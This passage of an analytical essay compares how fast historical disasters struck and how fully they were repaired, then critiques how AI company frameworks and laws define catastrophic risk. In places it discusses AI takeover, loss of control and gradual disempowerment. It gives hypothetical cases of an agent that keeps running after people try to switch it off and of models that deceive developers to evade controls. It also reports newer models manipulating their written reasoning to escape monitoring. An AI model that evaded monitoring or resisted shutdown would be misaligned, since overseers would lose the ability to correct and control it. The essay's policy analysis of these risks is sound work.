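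One copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the machine before the attack. The office's internet connection was too slow to send several hundred gigabytes to the engineers rebuilding the network in Britain, and nobody in the office had a British visa. An employee therefore flew to Nigeria and handed the hard drive to a colleague, who took it to London. (Maersk's head of security later gave a slightly different account. According to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*, he said the surviving copy was in Lagos, though he also credited a power cut.)

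After the NotPetya attack, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, according to its chairman, quoted in ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. It never recovered the business it lost in the meantime. The company expected to lose $200 million to $300 million (Paganini, 2018, *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*).

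Maersk was less prepared than its ten-day recovery suggests. Without the power cut, its engineers would probably have had to reconstruct the domain controllers' data from whatever else they could find, which would have been possible but might have taken far longer. Other companies can get the same protection on purpose by keeping a recent copy of this data disconnected from the network.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused a similar failure by accident. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a faulty update for Windows computers that used its software, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then the damage had spread to airlines, hospitals and businesses around the world. About 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike outage underscores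 software testing dilemmas* (2024).

Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many that had already received it kept crashing before they could download a correction. Technicians had to go to them and delete the faulty file by hand. Even so, 97% of the affected software was running again within a week. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that the figure was about 99% by 29 July. That is close to normal, because the number of connected machines usually varies by about 1% from week to week.

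The CrowdStrike outage was fairly easy to repair because the computers' own files were intact, but much of the lost money was gone for good. CRN's *CrowdStrike Says 99 Percent Of Windows Sensors Now Online* reports that Delta's chief executive put the airline's losses at $500 million. TMTPost's *CrowdStrike CEO Says 97% of Sensors Affected by Outage Back Online* cites an estimate of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies. AI did not cause this outage or NotPetya.

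### The outages and the theft of late 2026

People were quicker to suspect AI when several large systems failed within a week in November 2026. A Microsoft outage that began on 12 November lasted about 24 hours and affected 74 countries and territories, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Hospitals, universities and government offices lost email. The next day, a fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. On 16 November, a bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, and on 17 November Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had problems.

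Most of these services were working again within hours or about a day. Engineers had to repair faulty equipment and software but not recreate destroyed data. Passengers lost time, and some hospital staff spent a day without email, but the lasting harm seems to have been small.

The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that Microsoft also said AI agents hadn't caused its outage. Microsoft blamed a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* dates the defect to July and reports that it left more than 80% of Microsoft's gateway servers unresponsive. The defect had therefore existed for about four months before users experienced a sudden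 failure.

AI did have an indirect role in at least one case. It had helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, and organizations were rushing to install patches. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said this patching had caused the NSA's outage. Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* that Senator Mark Warner suspected the rush to patch had caused the wider series of failures. That may be true of some of them, but the aviation authority's trouble began when it replaced a router, and Microsoft hasn't explained what its summer fix was for.

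Thieves had used an AI tool more directly a few weeks earlier, when they stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, on 29 October. The FBI blamed North Korea, which denied it. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Binance's investigation traced the preparations to June. The attackers tricked one engineer into installing tampered software and another into downloading malicious code for a fake job interview. On 20 October, they used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two more engineers' machines. AI helped the thieves get further into the network, but the fake interview was a well-known trick, and people had spent months preparing the attack.

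The attackers took the first 233 million tokens from Binance in four minutes, according to iTnews' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*. Binance suspended withdrawals, but that didn't stop transfers the attackers could authorize themselves, and staff had to invent new procedures to revoke their permissions. The last unauthorized transfer came nearly four hours after the first.

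Help from other companies limited the loss. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) reports that Tether and Circle, which issue digital currencies tied to the dollar, were among the partners that helped freeze close to $3 billion within a day. Binance began to reopen withdrawals on 1 November. According to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026), it absorbed the loss instead of passing it on to customers, and two days later said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets.

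So most customers recovered within about a week, but Binance did not. About $3.5 billion, more than half of the stolen money, was never frozen. The FBI later obtained permission to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of the frozen money, as CBS News' *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* reports, but a court must still decide who gets it. If a poorer exchange had suffered the same theft, its customers might have borne the loss.

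Binance's security team had caught the first intrusion in June. It replaced the engineer's computer and changed his passwords. But the attackers had already learned what he did and who his colleagues were, and Binance could not undo that.

### Lost service and leaked secrets

Maersk nearly failed to recover because it had too few copies of its data. Engineers can restore a service from a backup, but a backup can't undo a leak, because the attacker has already read the secret and may have made further copies that nobody else knows about.

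A company can replace a stolen password, which makes the old one worthless. Nobody can do the same for a patient's medical history or the fact that a particular nurse spoke to a journalist, so leaking these is irreversible, although people may still limit the consequences, for instance by helping an exposed source move to another city.

The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 show how such a loss can begin years before anyone notices. OpenAI and Anthropic said that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. These weaknesses had always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to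 move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

This will restore the systems' security, but it won't protect everything people sent through them before the change. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that the NSA said adversaries were "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". An adversary who recorded a message in 2026 can keep it until someone works out how to read it. In Lawfare's *A Retrospective Post-Quantum Policy Problem*, Herb Lin complained in 2022 that policymakers had given this problem little or no attention. Lin thought the older kind of encryption had almost certainly protected nearly all classified US government messages since the 1970s.

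How much this matters depends on how long the secret has to last. Let S be the year someone sends a message, L the number of years it must stay secret, and B the year in which an adversary who recorded it becomes able to read it. The secret lasts long enough if

S + L < B

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 2036. The location of a meeting next week is safe, because nobody will care about it by then. A medical record sent in 2026 that should stay private for fifty years will be exposed for the last forty of them. If the hospital adopts stronger encryption in 2027 instead of 2030, it protects three more years of records, but neither date helps with the record from 2026. Unlike the earlier condition for correcting a process in time, this one includes no response time, because once someone has recorded the message, the hospital cannot make it unreadable again.

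Whether anyone will decrypt a given recording is uncertain. Eurasia Review's *Who Could Read Your Messages In 2036?* points out that it depends on the type of encryption, what the adversary captured and any other protection the message had. Still, prompt prevention is worth much more than good recovery plans in this case.

Even repairing the systems has limits. The NSA warned that some components that check whether a device's software is genuine may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. An agency that buys the wrong equipment now may have to replace it later, which would be expensive but at least possible.

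### Bombed cities and cyclones

The Allied bombing of Japan destroyed 2.2 million buildings, almost half the buildings in the 66 cities it targeted. It killed about 300,000 people and left 40% of the cities' population homeless. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, asked whether the bombing permanently changed the relative sizes of Japanese cities.

The study used population figures for 303 cities from 1925 to 1965. About 80% of these cities had almost no damage, so bombed cities could be compared with others in the same country. The study tested how much of the wartime change in each city's share of the population had disappeared by 1960. To separate the effect of bombing from other wartime changes, it used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident.

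Their calculation estimates ρ − 1, where ρ is the fraction of a shock that remains at the end of the period. A result of 0 would mean that the whole change was permanent, and −1 would mean that it had disappeared. They found −1.05, so the typical city had regained its former relative size by 1960. After they adjusted for each city's growth rate before the war, the result was −0.76 for 1960 and −1.03 for 1965, which implies that the cities had made up about three quarters of the loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

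Davis and Weinstein attribute this partly to the harbours, rivers and plains, which were as useful after the bombing as before. The most powerful attacks also came only in the last five months of the war and then stopped, and most of the residents the cities lost had fled and could return. Money for rebuilding particular cities helped a little, but in the four most heavily destroyed, it accounted for less than one percentage point of growth between 1947 and 1960, when their populations grew by 55% to 96%.

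Returning refugees can't fully explain the recovery, because the atomic bomb immediately killed about a fifth of Hiroshima's population and the city still returned to its earlier growth trend, though it took somewhat longer than other cities. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that the pattern of activity within Hiroshima recovered within five years. In their model, people had strong reasons to locate near one another, which drew them back towards the old centre. But the model also allowed a stable outcome in which the centre didn't recover, so the survival of the land didn't guarantee recovery.

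West German cities recovered much as Japanese ones had, but East German cities, rebuilt under a different economic system, did not follow the same pattern, according to research described in Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*. This is another reason for caution, because how long physical damage lasts may depend on the institutions under which cities are rebuilt.

Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, reached a much gloomier conclusion about tropical cyclones. They reconstructed the winds of 6,712 storms between 1950 and 2008 and calculated each country's exposure to them. They then compared each country's economic growth before and after a storm, allowing for earlier storms and for national and global trends. Because the timing and path of a storm are largely random, this comparison is a good way to separate the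 storm's effect from other causes of slow growth.

A cyclone usually passes over a place within one or two days, but Hsiang and Jina found that twenty years after one stronger than 90% of those in their data, income per person was 7.4% lower than it would otherwise have been. Growth was slightly slower for about fifteen years, with no later rebound. The effects were similar in rich and poor countries, and larger in countries with less experience of cyclones.

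They suggest that people may pay to replace homes with money they would otherwise have invested more productively. The country then has its houses back but fewer new factories than it would have had. The loss would be easy to miss because the economy keeps growing and nobody can see the factories it didn't build.

Suppose a country's income normally grows by 2% a year, and a storm lowers this to 1.5% for fifteen years before it returns to 2%. After those fifteen years, income is 25% higher than before the storm. Without the storm it would have been 35% higher, so the country is about 7% poorer than it would have been. If growth stays at 2% from then on, it will never close that gap. The country has easily recovered if recovery means regaining its earlier income, but not if it means returning to the path it was on.

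The two studies seem to disagree partly because they measured different things. Davis and Weinstein measured cities' shares of the national population. If the war had made every Japanese city permanently poorer by the same proportion, each could still have regained its old share. Hsiang and Jina measured national income against its expected path, so a loss shared by the whole country would show up in their results. The bombed cities could also draw people from the rest of Japan, while a country has fewer places to turn to for replacing what it has lost. The findings are compatible, and Davis and Weinstein's result doesn't show that the war did Japan no lasting harm.

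*The growth effects of tropical cyclones in the U.S* (2023) found that cyclones reduced growth in Florida's counties for about three years, after which the effect was no longer significant. A county that grows more slowly for three years and then returns to its normal rate is still below its old path unless it later grows faster than normal, so this result doesn't show that the counties fully recovered. In some other states, growth rose in the years after a storm, which is better evidence that people were making up the loss.

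By the standard used for AI risks, even the national losses that Hsiang and Jina found may be reversible. A country 7% below its expected income still has schools, courts, voters and investors, and better policies could raise its growth. But faster growth later wouldn't undo the poorer years, and a population's return to trend doesn't bring back the people who died in the storm or the bombing.

### Ozone, cod and democracy

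In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply each spring. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later and repeatedly tightened it until countries had phased out nearly all the chemicals it covered.

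Repairing the ozone layer takes much longer than agreeing to protect it. Some CFCs remain in the atmosphere for about a century. A 2023 UN-backed assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, but only by about 2066 over Antarctica. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the layer can restore itself if people stop destroying it, but the extra skin cancers people got in the meantime are irreversible. Recovery was also easier because only a few industries made the chemicals, they could develop substitutes, and richer countries paid into a fund to help others switch.

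In this case, scientists used theory to warn of the danger before the worst damage occurred, and the protection didn't depend on every country complying. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had unexpectedly risen. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Without good measurements, they might have missed the rise.

Newfoundland's cod fared worse. Large trawlers began to take enormous catches in the 1950s and 1960s, and the catch of northern cod peaked in 1968. Canada extended its control to 200 miles from the coast in 1977 and expected the fish to recover. But scientists overestimated how many were left, partly because boats were getting better at finding the remaining shoals. This kept the catch per boat, the most convenient measure of the stock, high even as the stock declined.

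The Canadian government stopped commercial fishing for northern cod in July 1992 and hoped to reopen it after two years. About 30,000 people lost their work. The government officially ended the moratorium 32 years later, in 2024, with a catch limit of only 18,000 tonnes, compared with a peak catch of about 800,000. By then the stock had partly recovered but was still far below its historical size.

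Stopping the harm was therefore enough to save the fish from extinction, but it didn't bring the old fishery back as soon as anyone had planned. Workers received government payments, and some boats switched to crab and shrimp, which became very valuable. The province's economy eventually recovered better than the cod did. But many people moved away, and those who lost their jobs would have had to wait 32 years to get them back.

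Political decline is harder to measure than ozone levels or fish stocks, but it is closer to the slow loss of influence that people fear from AI. In *When autocratization is reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2025) studied periods since 1900 in which countries became less democratic. They identified 102 "U-turns" up to 2023, in which such a decline was soon followed by, and linked to, a return towards democracy. Recent examples include Brazil, Zambia and the Maldives.

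About 52% of all democratic declines became U-turns, as did 73% of those in the last thirty years. In 90% of the U-turns, democracy returned to its previous level or a better one. Multiplying 52% by 90% suggests that about 47% of all declines were fully reversed in this way. Full recovery is therefore not rare, but a country that has just started to decline can't count on it.

The other half weren't necessarily irreversible. A country may become democratic again after decades of dictatorship, but this wouldn't count as a U-turn because the decline and the recovery were too far apart. A return to the same democracy score also doesn't restore everything. Prisoners have lost years of their lives, exiles may not return, and dismissed judges may have retired by the time a new government wants them back.

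Successful reversals depended on people who still had some power. Voters could remove a government, courts could block it, and soldiers or officials could refuse its orders. The theories of AI lock-in discussed earlier predict that AI would weaken these powers. The historical success rate may therefore overstate the chance of reversal in a country that no longer needs its citizens' work or cooperation.

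### What survivors can learn from surviving

The times taken by these disasters and their repairs vary enormously.

| Case | Main damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Binance theft | About four hours | About a week for most customers; more than half the money never frozen |
| CrowdStrike failure | About an hour | Ten days for 99% of machines |
| NotPetya at Maersk | Hours | Ten days to reinstall its systems |
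| Severe cyclone | One or two days | National income still below trend after 20 years |
| Bombing of Japanese cities | Mostly five months | 15 to 20 years to regain relative size |
| Northern cod | About three decades | Partial after 32 years |
| Ozone depletion | Decades | Expected by about 2066 over Antarctica |

The slow harms generally took longer to repair, but this isn't a general rule, because cyclones don't fit it and the cases aren't a random sample. The digital failures were quick to fix mainly because engineers can copy software in minutes, whereas fish have to breed and CFCs have to break down.

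For existential risks, a more serious problem is that humanity survived every disaster on the list. If 1,000 worlds each suffered ten great shocks, and each shock had a 10% chance of killing everyone in that world, only about 349 worlds would still have survivors. Historians in those worlds could truthfully write that humanity had recovered from all ten shocks, but so could historians in worlds where such shocks could never kill everyone.

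The researchers Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom call this an "anthropic shadow". It hides the disasters that would have left nobody to study them. Our survival may still be some evidence that we live in the safe kind of world. If we began with even odds between the two kinds of world, and treated ours as a random choice from all the worlds with survivors, the chance that ours is the safe kind would rise to 74%. Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right way to reason, and the calculation applies only to shocks people have already faced.

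The shadow doesn't hide smaller permanent losses, such as bankrupt companies, abandoned fishing villages and extinct species, so we can learn what prevented their recovery. Past cases are therefore useful for judging whether a country could survive an attack on its banks or power grid. They are much weaker evidence that humanity could recover if every country lost these at the same time.

In most of these cases, the victims could rely on people who were less badly affected. Maersk could buy tens of thousands of computers because the factories that made them were still running. Japan had about 240 cities that the bombing had barely damaged, and after the war its former enemy helped it rebuild. Newfoundland's fishing families received money from the rest of Canada. Ozone depletion was global, but economies and governments still worked well enough to solve it.

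A worldwide catastrophe would leave much less outside help. Recovery might still be possible, because some regions might be in better condition than others, and people could rebuild slowly from what they had. But planners shouldn't assume that a thousand companies could all recover at once in the ten days Maersk needed, because they would be competing for the same computers, engineers and flights.

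People in these cases also faced either no opponents or opponents with limited power. NotPetya's creators didn't send anyone to destroy the hard drive on its way to London. The Binance thieves kept taking money while staff tried to stop them, but couldn't prevent Tether and Circle from freezing nearly half of it.

Autocrats most resemble the opponent people fear in an AI takeover, because they deliberately try to stop others from restoring what they have taken away. Nord and her colleagues' results suggest that autocrats often fail at this, but also often succeed for a long time. Even the successful ones controlled only part of the world, so their opponents could organize abroad and other governments could pressure them. They also depended on soldiers and officials who grew old, changed their minds or disobeyed.

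## How laws and company rules define catastrophe

NotPetya and the Binance theft each had a clear date, identifiable victims and measurable financial losses. Lawmakers and AI companies mostly define a catastrophe by the same features. Their definitions determine what a developer must test for, report to a government or guard against before releasing a model. Other laws or teams may deal with the dangers these definitions leave out, but these rules don't require anyone to look for them.

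### "Instantaneous or irremediable"

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) set rules for deciding when an AI model was too dangerous to release. It covered only risks that were plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (nobody could cause the same harm on that scale or at that cost with existing tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) adopted very similar wording and acknowledged Meta's influence in a footnote. Under this framework, OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

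This is version 2 of OpenAI's framework, which the company was still applying in September 2026. That month, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had promised a revision in August.

OpenAI calls an outcome "instantaneous" if people feel its severe harm as soon as it occurs, and "irremediable" if that harm is inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it. The two properties are different, but OpenAI's test joins them with "or", so either one satisfies it.

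| Harm | Passes under "or" | Would pass under "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden and recoverable | Yes | No |
| Sudden and irreversible | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual and irreversible | Yes | No |
| Gradual and recoverable | No | No |

The test doesn't show whether a risk qualified because it was sudden or because it was irreversible. OpenAI's High and Critical capability levels don't show this either, because they depend on whether a model makes an existing threat worse or creates an unprecedented one. OpenAI does explain its reasoning for AI self-improvement. The danger begins with a rapid acceleration in capabilities, but OpenAI says it tracks this risk partly because it is "potentially irremediable".

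The criterion can cover slow processes. OpenAI measures speed from when the outcome occurs, so a disaster that took thirty years to build up could still count as instantaneous. Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which years of slow damage end in blackouts on three continents, would pass this part of the test. A harm can also become inevitable long before it occurs, as the loss of an ice sheet does once the sheet passes its point of no return.

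Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the company's earlier rules in April 2026, keeps the criterion but adds a confusing explanation. Meta writes that some catastrophic harms may not satisfy all four criteria because, for example, they may "unfold gradually or be partially remediable". But because the criterion uses "or", a harm fails it only if it is both gradual and remediable. Meta's explanation would be correct only if the criterion used "and". Perhaps Meta meant the explanation loosely, but an employee who followed it would exclude gradual, irreversible harms that the criterion includes.

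Meta also requires a catastrophic outcome to have "potentially irreversible" effects. Taken literally, this would exclude a huge cyberattack whose damage engineers could certainly repair. But Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes includes attacks that cause "significant financial loss", such as ransomware attacks, so Meta probably doesn't read the requirement that strictly.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* loses the distinction between sudden and irreversible harm by shortening OpenAI's fifth criterion to "irreversible", which would exclude a sudden attack whose damage people could repair.

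### Persuasion and nuclear weapons

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework when it introduced its criteria. In the change log, it wrote that it would handle persuasion in other ways, including its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI doesn't say which criterion persuasion failed, but it refers to its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. That suggests persuasion failed on severity. A propaganda campaign that permanently destroyed trust in a country's elections might be irremediable, but it could be hard to link to a number of deaths or a dollar loss. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that the company was downgrading and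 excluding key risk areas, and warned that the change log was incomplete.

OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list for further research. A nuclear explosion is sudden, and the deaths it causes are irreversible, so the fifth criterion can't explain the move. OpenAI says it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that anyone building a weapon would still need fissile material and specialized equipment. So a risk can be sudden and irreversible and still stay off the tracked list, partly because the company can't measure it properly.

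### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53 (2025), a transparency law for developers of the most advanced AI models, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The definition does not mention speed or reversibility.

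The law covers only incidents in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

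New York now uses the same definition as California. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closer to California's law and delayed its enforcement until January 2027. The amended text, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and also requires that the harm arise from a single incident.

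In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with such laws. Its definition of systemic risk "includes" foreseeable risks of severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident, so a risk can qualify without reaching either figure. The framework also covers "harmful manipulation", including campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes, which is close to the persuasion risk OpenAI excluded from its other framework. But the company calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no capability tiers for it.

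OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. The financial threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* is hundreds of times higher than the other framework's.

### Speed and reversibility as separate entries

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to treating speed and irreversibility separately. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its list of characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk includes "high velocity" and "difficult or impossible to reverse" as separate entries. This is better than a single test that either property can satisfy, because a developer can record that a risk is slow but irreversible.

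However, developers may not carry the distinction into their own rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the EU code, sorts models into risk tiers by what they can do. A model reaches the top cyber tier, for instance, if it can attack well-defended systems without human help, whether or not the victims could recover.

Academic classifications can also miss the difference between sudden and irreversible catastrophes. Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, alongside others such as cyberattacks. It compares the risks on seven dimensions (intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order), but speed and reversibility are not among them. The names show that one kind of loss of control is faster than the other, but the dimensions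 don't show whether people could recover from either, or how fast a cyberattack would be by comparison.

### Four cases

The definitions are easier to compare if we apply them to the same four examples. In the first, an AI agent acting without human supervision attacks a group of banks and causes $1.2 billion of property damage, which engineers repair within a month. In the second, amateurs use a model's expert advice to make and release a virus that kills millions. In the third, humanity is gradually disempowered over thirty years while every AI system does what its users ask. In the fourth, a company publishes a model's weights and nobody is harmed in the first year.

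| Definition | Cyberattack | Engineered pandemic | Gradual disempowerment | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | No, too small | Yes | Probably not, hard to measure or count | Depends on the model's capabilities |
| Meta | Probably | Yes | Not yet, needs more research | Depends on the model's capabilities |
| California and New York | Yes | Yes | No, no single incident | Only if a qualifying incident is foreseeable |
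| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Yes | Yes | Unclear, fits no listed category well | Depends on the model's capabilities |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably | Yes | Possibly, as a risk to society as a whole | Depends on the risks that may follow |

The cyberattack meets OpenAI's fifth criterion, because it affects the banks immediately, but it falls far short of the company's threshold for severe harm. OpenAI still tracks cybersecurity, because the same capabilities could cause much worse attacks. Small changes in the facts would also change the result under California's law. If a criminal gang had directed the agent throughout, the attack wouldn't qualify, however much it cost. The theft from Binance in October 2026 was more than six times the state's financial threshold, but a similar theft directed by people would fall outside the definition even if a frontier model had helped.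 After an outage like CrowdStrike's, a court might also have to decide how much lost business counts as lost property.

Every definition covers the pandemic, but for different reasons. If the virus spread unnoticed for weeks, people might not feel the harm immediately, but the deaths would be irremediable. Under California's law, an outbreak that lasted two years could count as a single incident because it began with one release. The same legal term would apply to an attack that killed 60 people and one that killed everyone.

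The definitions exclude gradual disempowerment mainly for reasons other than its speed. If people lost their influence permanently, that would satisfy the "irremediable" half of OpenAI's fifth criterion. But nobody has a good test for how much a model contributes to that loss, and people who lose influence may stay healthy and even get richer, so there might be no deaths or economic damage to count. California's law requires a single incident, and none of the three kinds it lists covers a system that obediently does the work people give it.

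Meta's definition of loss of control is based on irreversibility and doesn't require the loss to be sudden. Under this definition, people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have a large effect on the world, and they "cannot feasibly regain" that ability. Meta also describes how staff might lose their skills through long dependence on AI, until it was no longer feasible for people to intervene effectively. But it puts this among the "emerging" outcomes that it can't yet evaluate well enough to include. The measurable outcomes it does include are a developer's loss of the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment and to monitor it afterwards.

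OpenAI's definition of loss of control in the *Frontier Governance Framework* is broader in one respect, because it includes cases where people can regain control. An AI agent that kept running for an hour after people tried to switch it off could qualify. But a government might be able to switch off every AI system it used and still be unable to run the country without them. It could therefore lose control of its affairs without losing control of any model in OpenAI's sense.

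Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, but none of the definitions includes losing the ability to withdraw a model as a harm in itself. They cover what the model might do after release, which can still lead to strict tests. OpenAI may review a model again if it decides to release the weights, and Meta tests what people could do by retraining the model.

A model's release is harder to deal with when nobody could have foreseen the danger. The company may have assessed the model honestly and found no catastrophic risk, because California's definition covers only foreseeable risks. If researchers discover the danger later, the company can update its report but can't recall the copies already released.

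### Why drafters want an incident

These rules have a good defence, which is that a regulator can enforce a duty only if it can tell who has broken it and when. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the law required companies to report their contribution to gradual disempowerment, no one would know when the 15 days began. Dozens of companies might have sold software to the same ministry over thirty years, and each could truthfully say that the ministry would otherwise have bought a competitor's product.

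Measurable thresholds can also lead a company to act before any harm occurs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI required monitoring whenever the model used tools and applied its strictest security to work involving it. The company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, though a separate security incident contributed to that decision. A vague warning about society's growing dependence on AI would probably not have led OpenAI to pause training.

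Drafters can also argue that they never meant these rules to cover everything. Meta uses other safety processes for harms that are gradual or can be partly remedied, and it designed its criteria so that its staff could implement the framework. California's legislators wrote that they wanted "targeted interventions".

But a per-incident threshold misses harm spread across many incidents. If AI agents committed 500 unrelated thefts of $10 million each, they would take $5 billion in total, but no single theft would come near California's threshold. One theft of $1.1 billion would qualify, even if the victim recovered all the money. SB 53 doesn't define "single incident", so a prosecutor might try to combine thefts by the same model, but that would be much harder if many models were involved.

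The dated event that a law needs can be something other than the harm itself. SB 53 already requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. They must also report a model that deceives them to evade their controls if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Legislators could attach similar duties to other steps that are hard to reverse. For example, before closing its last department that works without AI, a tax office might have to show that its staff could still do the work themselves. An inspector could check this on a particular day, without proving that any one company had disempowered anybody.

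Such a duty would probably need a separate law, because it would fall on the organizations that use AI, and SB 53 regulates developers. California's Department of Technology is unlikely to suggest one under the existing review process. From January 2027, it must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but legislators didn't ask it to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

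## How merging the two distorts the choice of strategy

A government that decides to act on a danger must still choose between preventing the harm and preparing to recover from it. It can easily choose badly if it treats the speed of the harm as a sign of whether people will recover. Four mistakes of this kind appear in the debate about AI, although the people who come closest to making them often add qualifications that make their full positions more reasonable.

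### "It will be gradual, so we can correct it"

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a change in the company's view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive in a single leap, so it treated early systems with unusual caution and at first withheld GPT-2, a language model, for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. It argues that in that case people learn to make the next system safe by using the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

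Correcting faults after release works when users notice the faults and engineers can fix them. Suppose a company releases a slightly better model every six months for ten years and corrects every fault that anyone reports. The twentieth model may be excellent, but by then the ministries that use it may employ nobody who can work without it. No user would have reported this dependence as a fault, and releasing another model wouldn't fix it.

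OpenAI doesn't claim that gradual progress guarantees recovery. One of its documents allows for an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" and warns that lessons from earlier models aren't definitive for later ones. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also from OpenAI, says only that releasing weaker versions helps to minimize situations in which people get only one shot. For recovery to be guaranteed, people would have to notice trouble in time. The economist Robin Hanson expects them to see concrete signs before it is too late, as he explains in AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He may be right, but slow progress doesn't guarantee that the signs will come in time.

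By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist sounded much less confident. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. One of OpenAI's main ways to learn from its current models is to read the reasoning they write out as they work. He reports that this is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. If that continues, people could gradually lose the ability to learn from each model.

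### "It will be sudden, so prevent it at any cost"

Few people say this outright. The nearest example is probably Derek Thompson's case for extraordinary government action, which Kapoor and Narayanan responded to in 2026. By their account, he points to cyberattacks and biological threats and expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many new areas. He doesn't say "at any cost", and they complain that his proposals are vague.

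His two examples may need different policies. An attack on hospital computers and the release of an engineered virus could both happen faster than a government can respond. Engineers can usually restore the computers, but deaths from the virus are permanent, and in the worst case there may be no survivors. A ban on releasing certain models might be justified if it prevented the pandemic but not if it only prevented the cyberattack.

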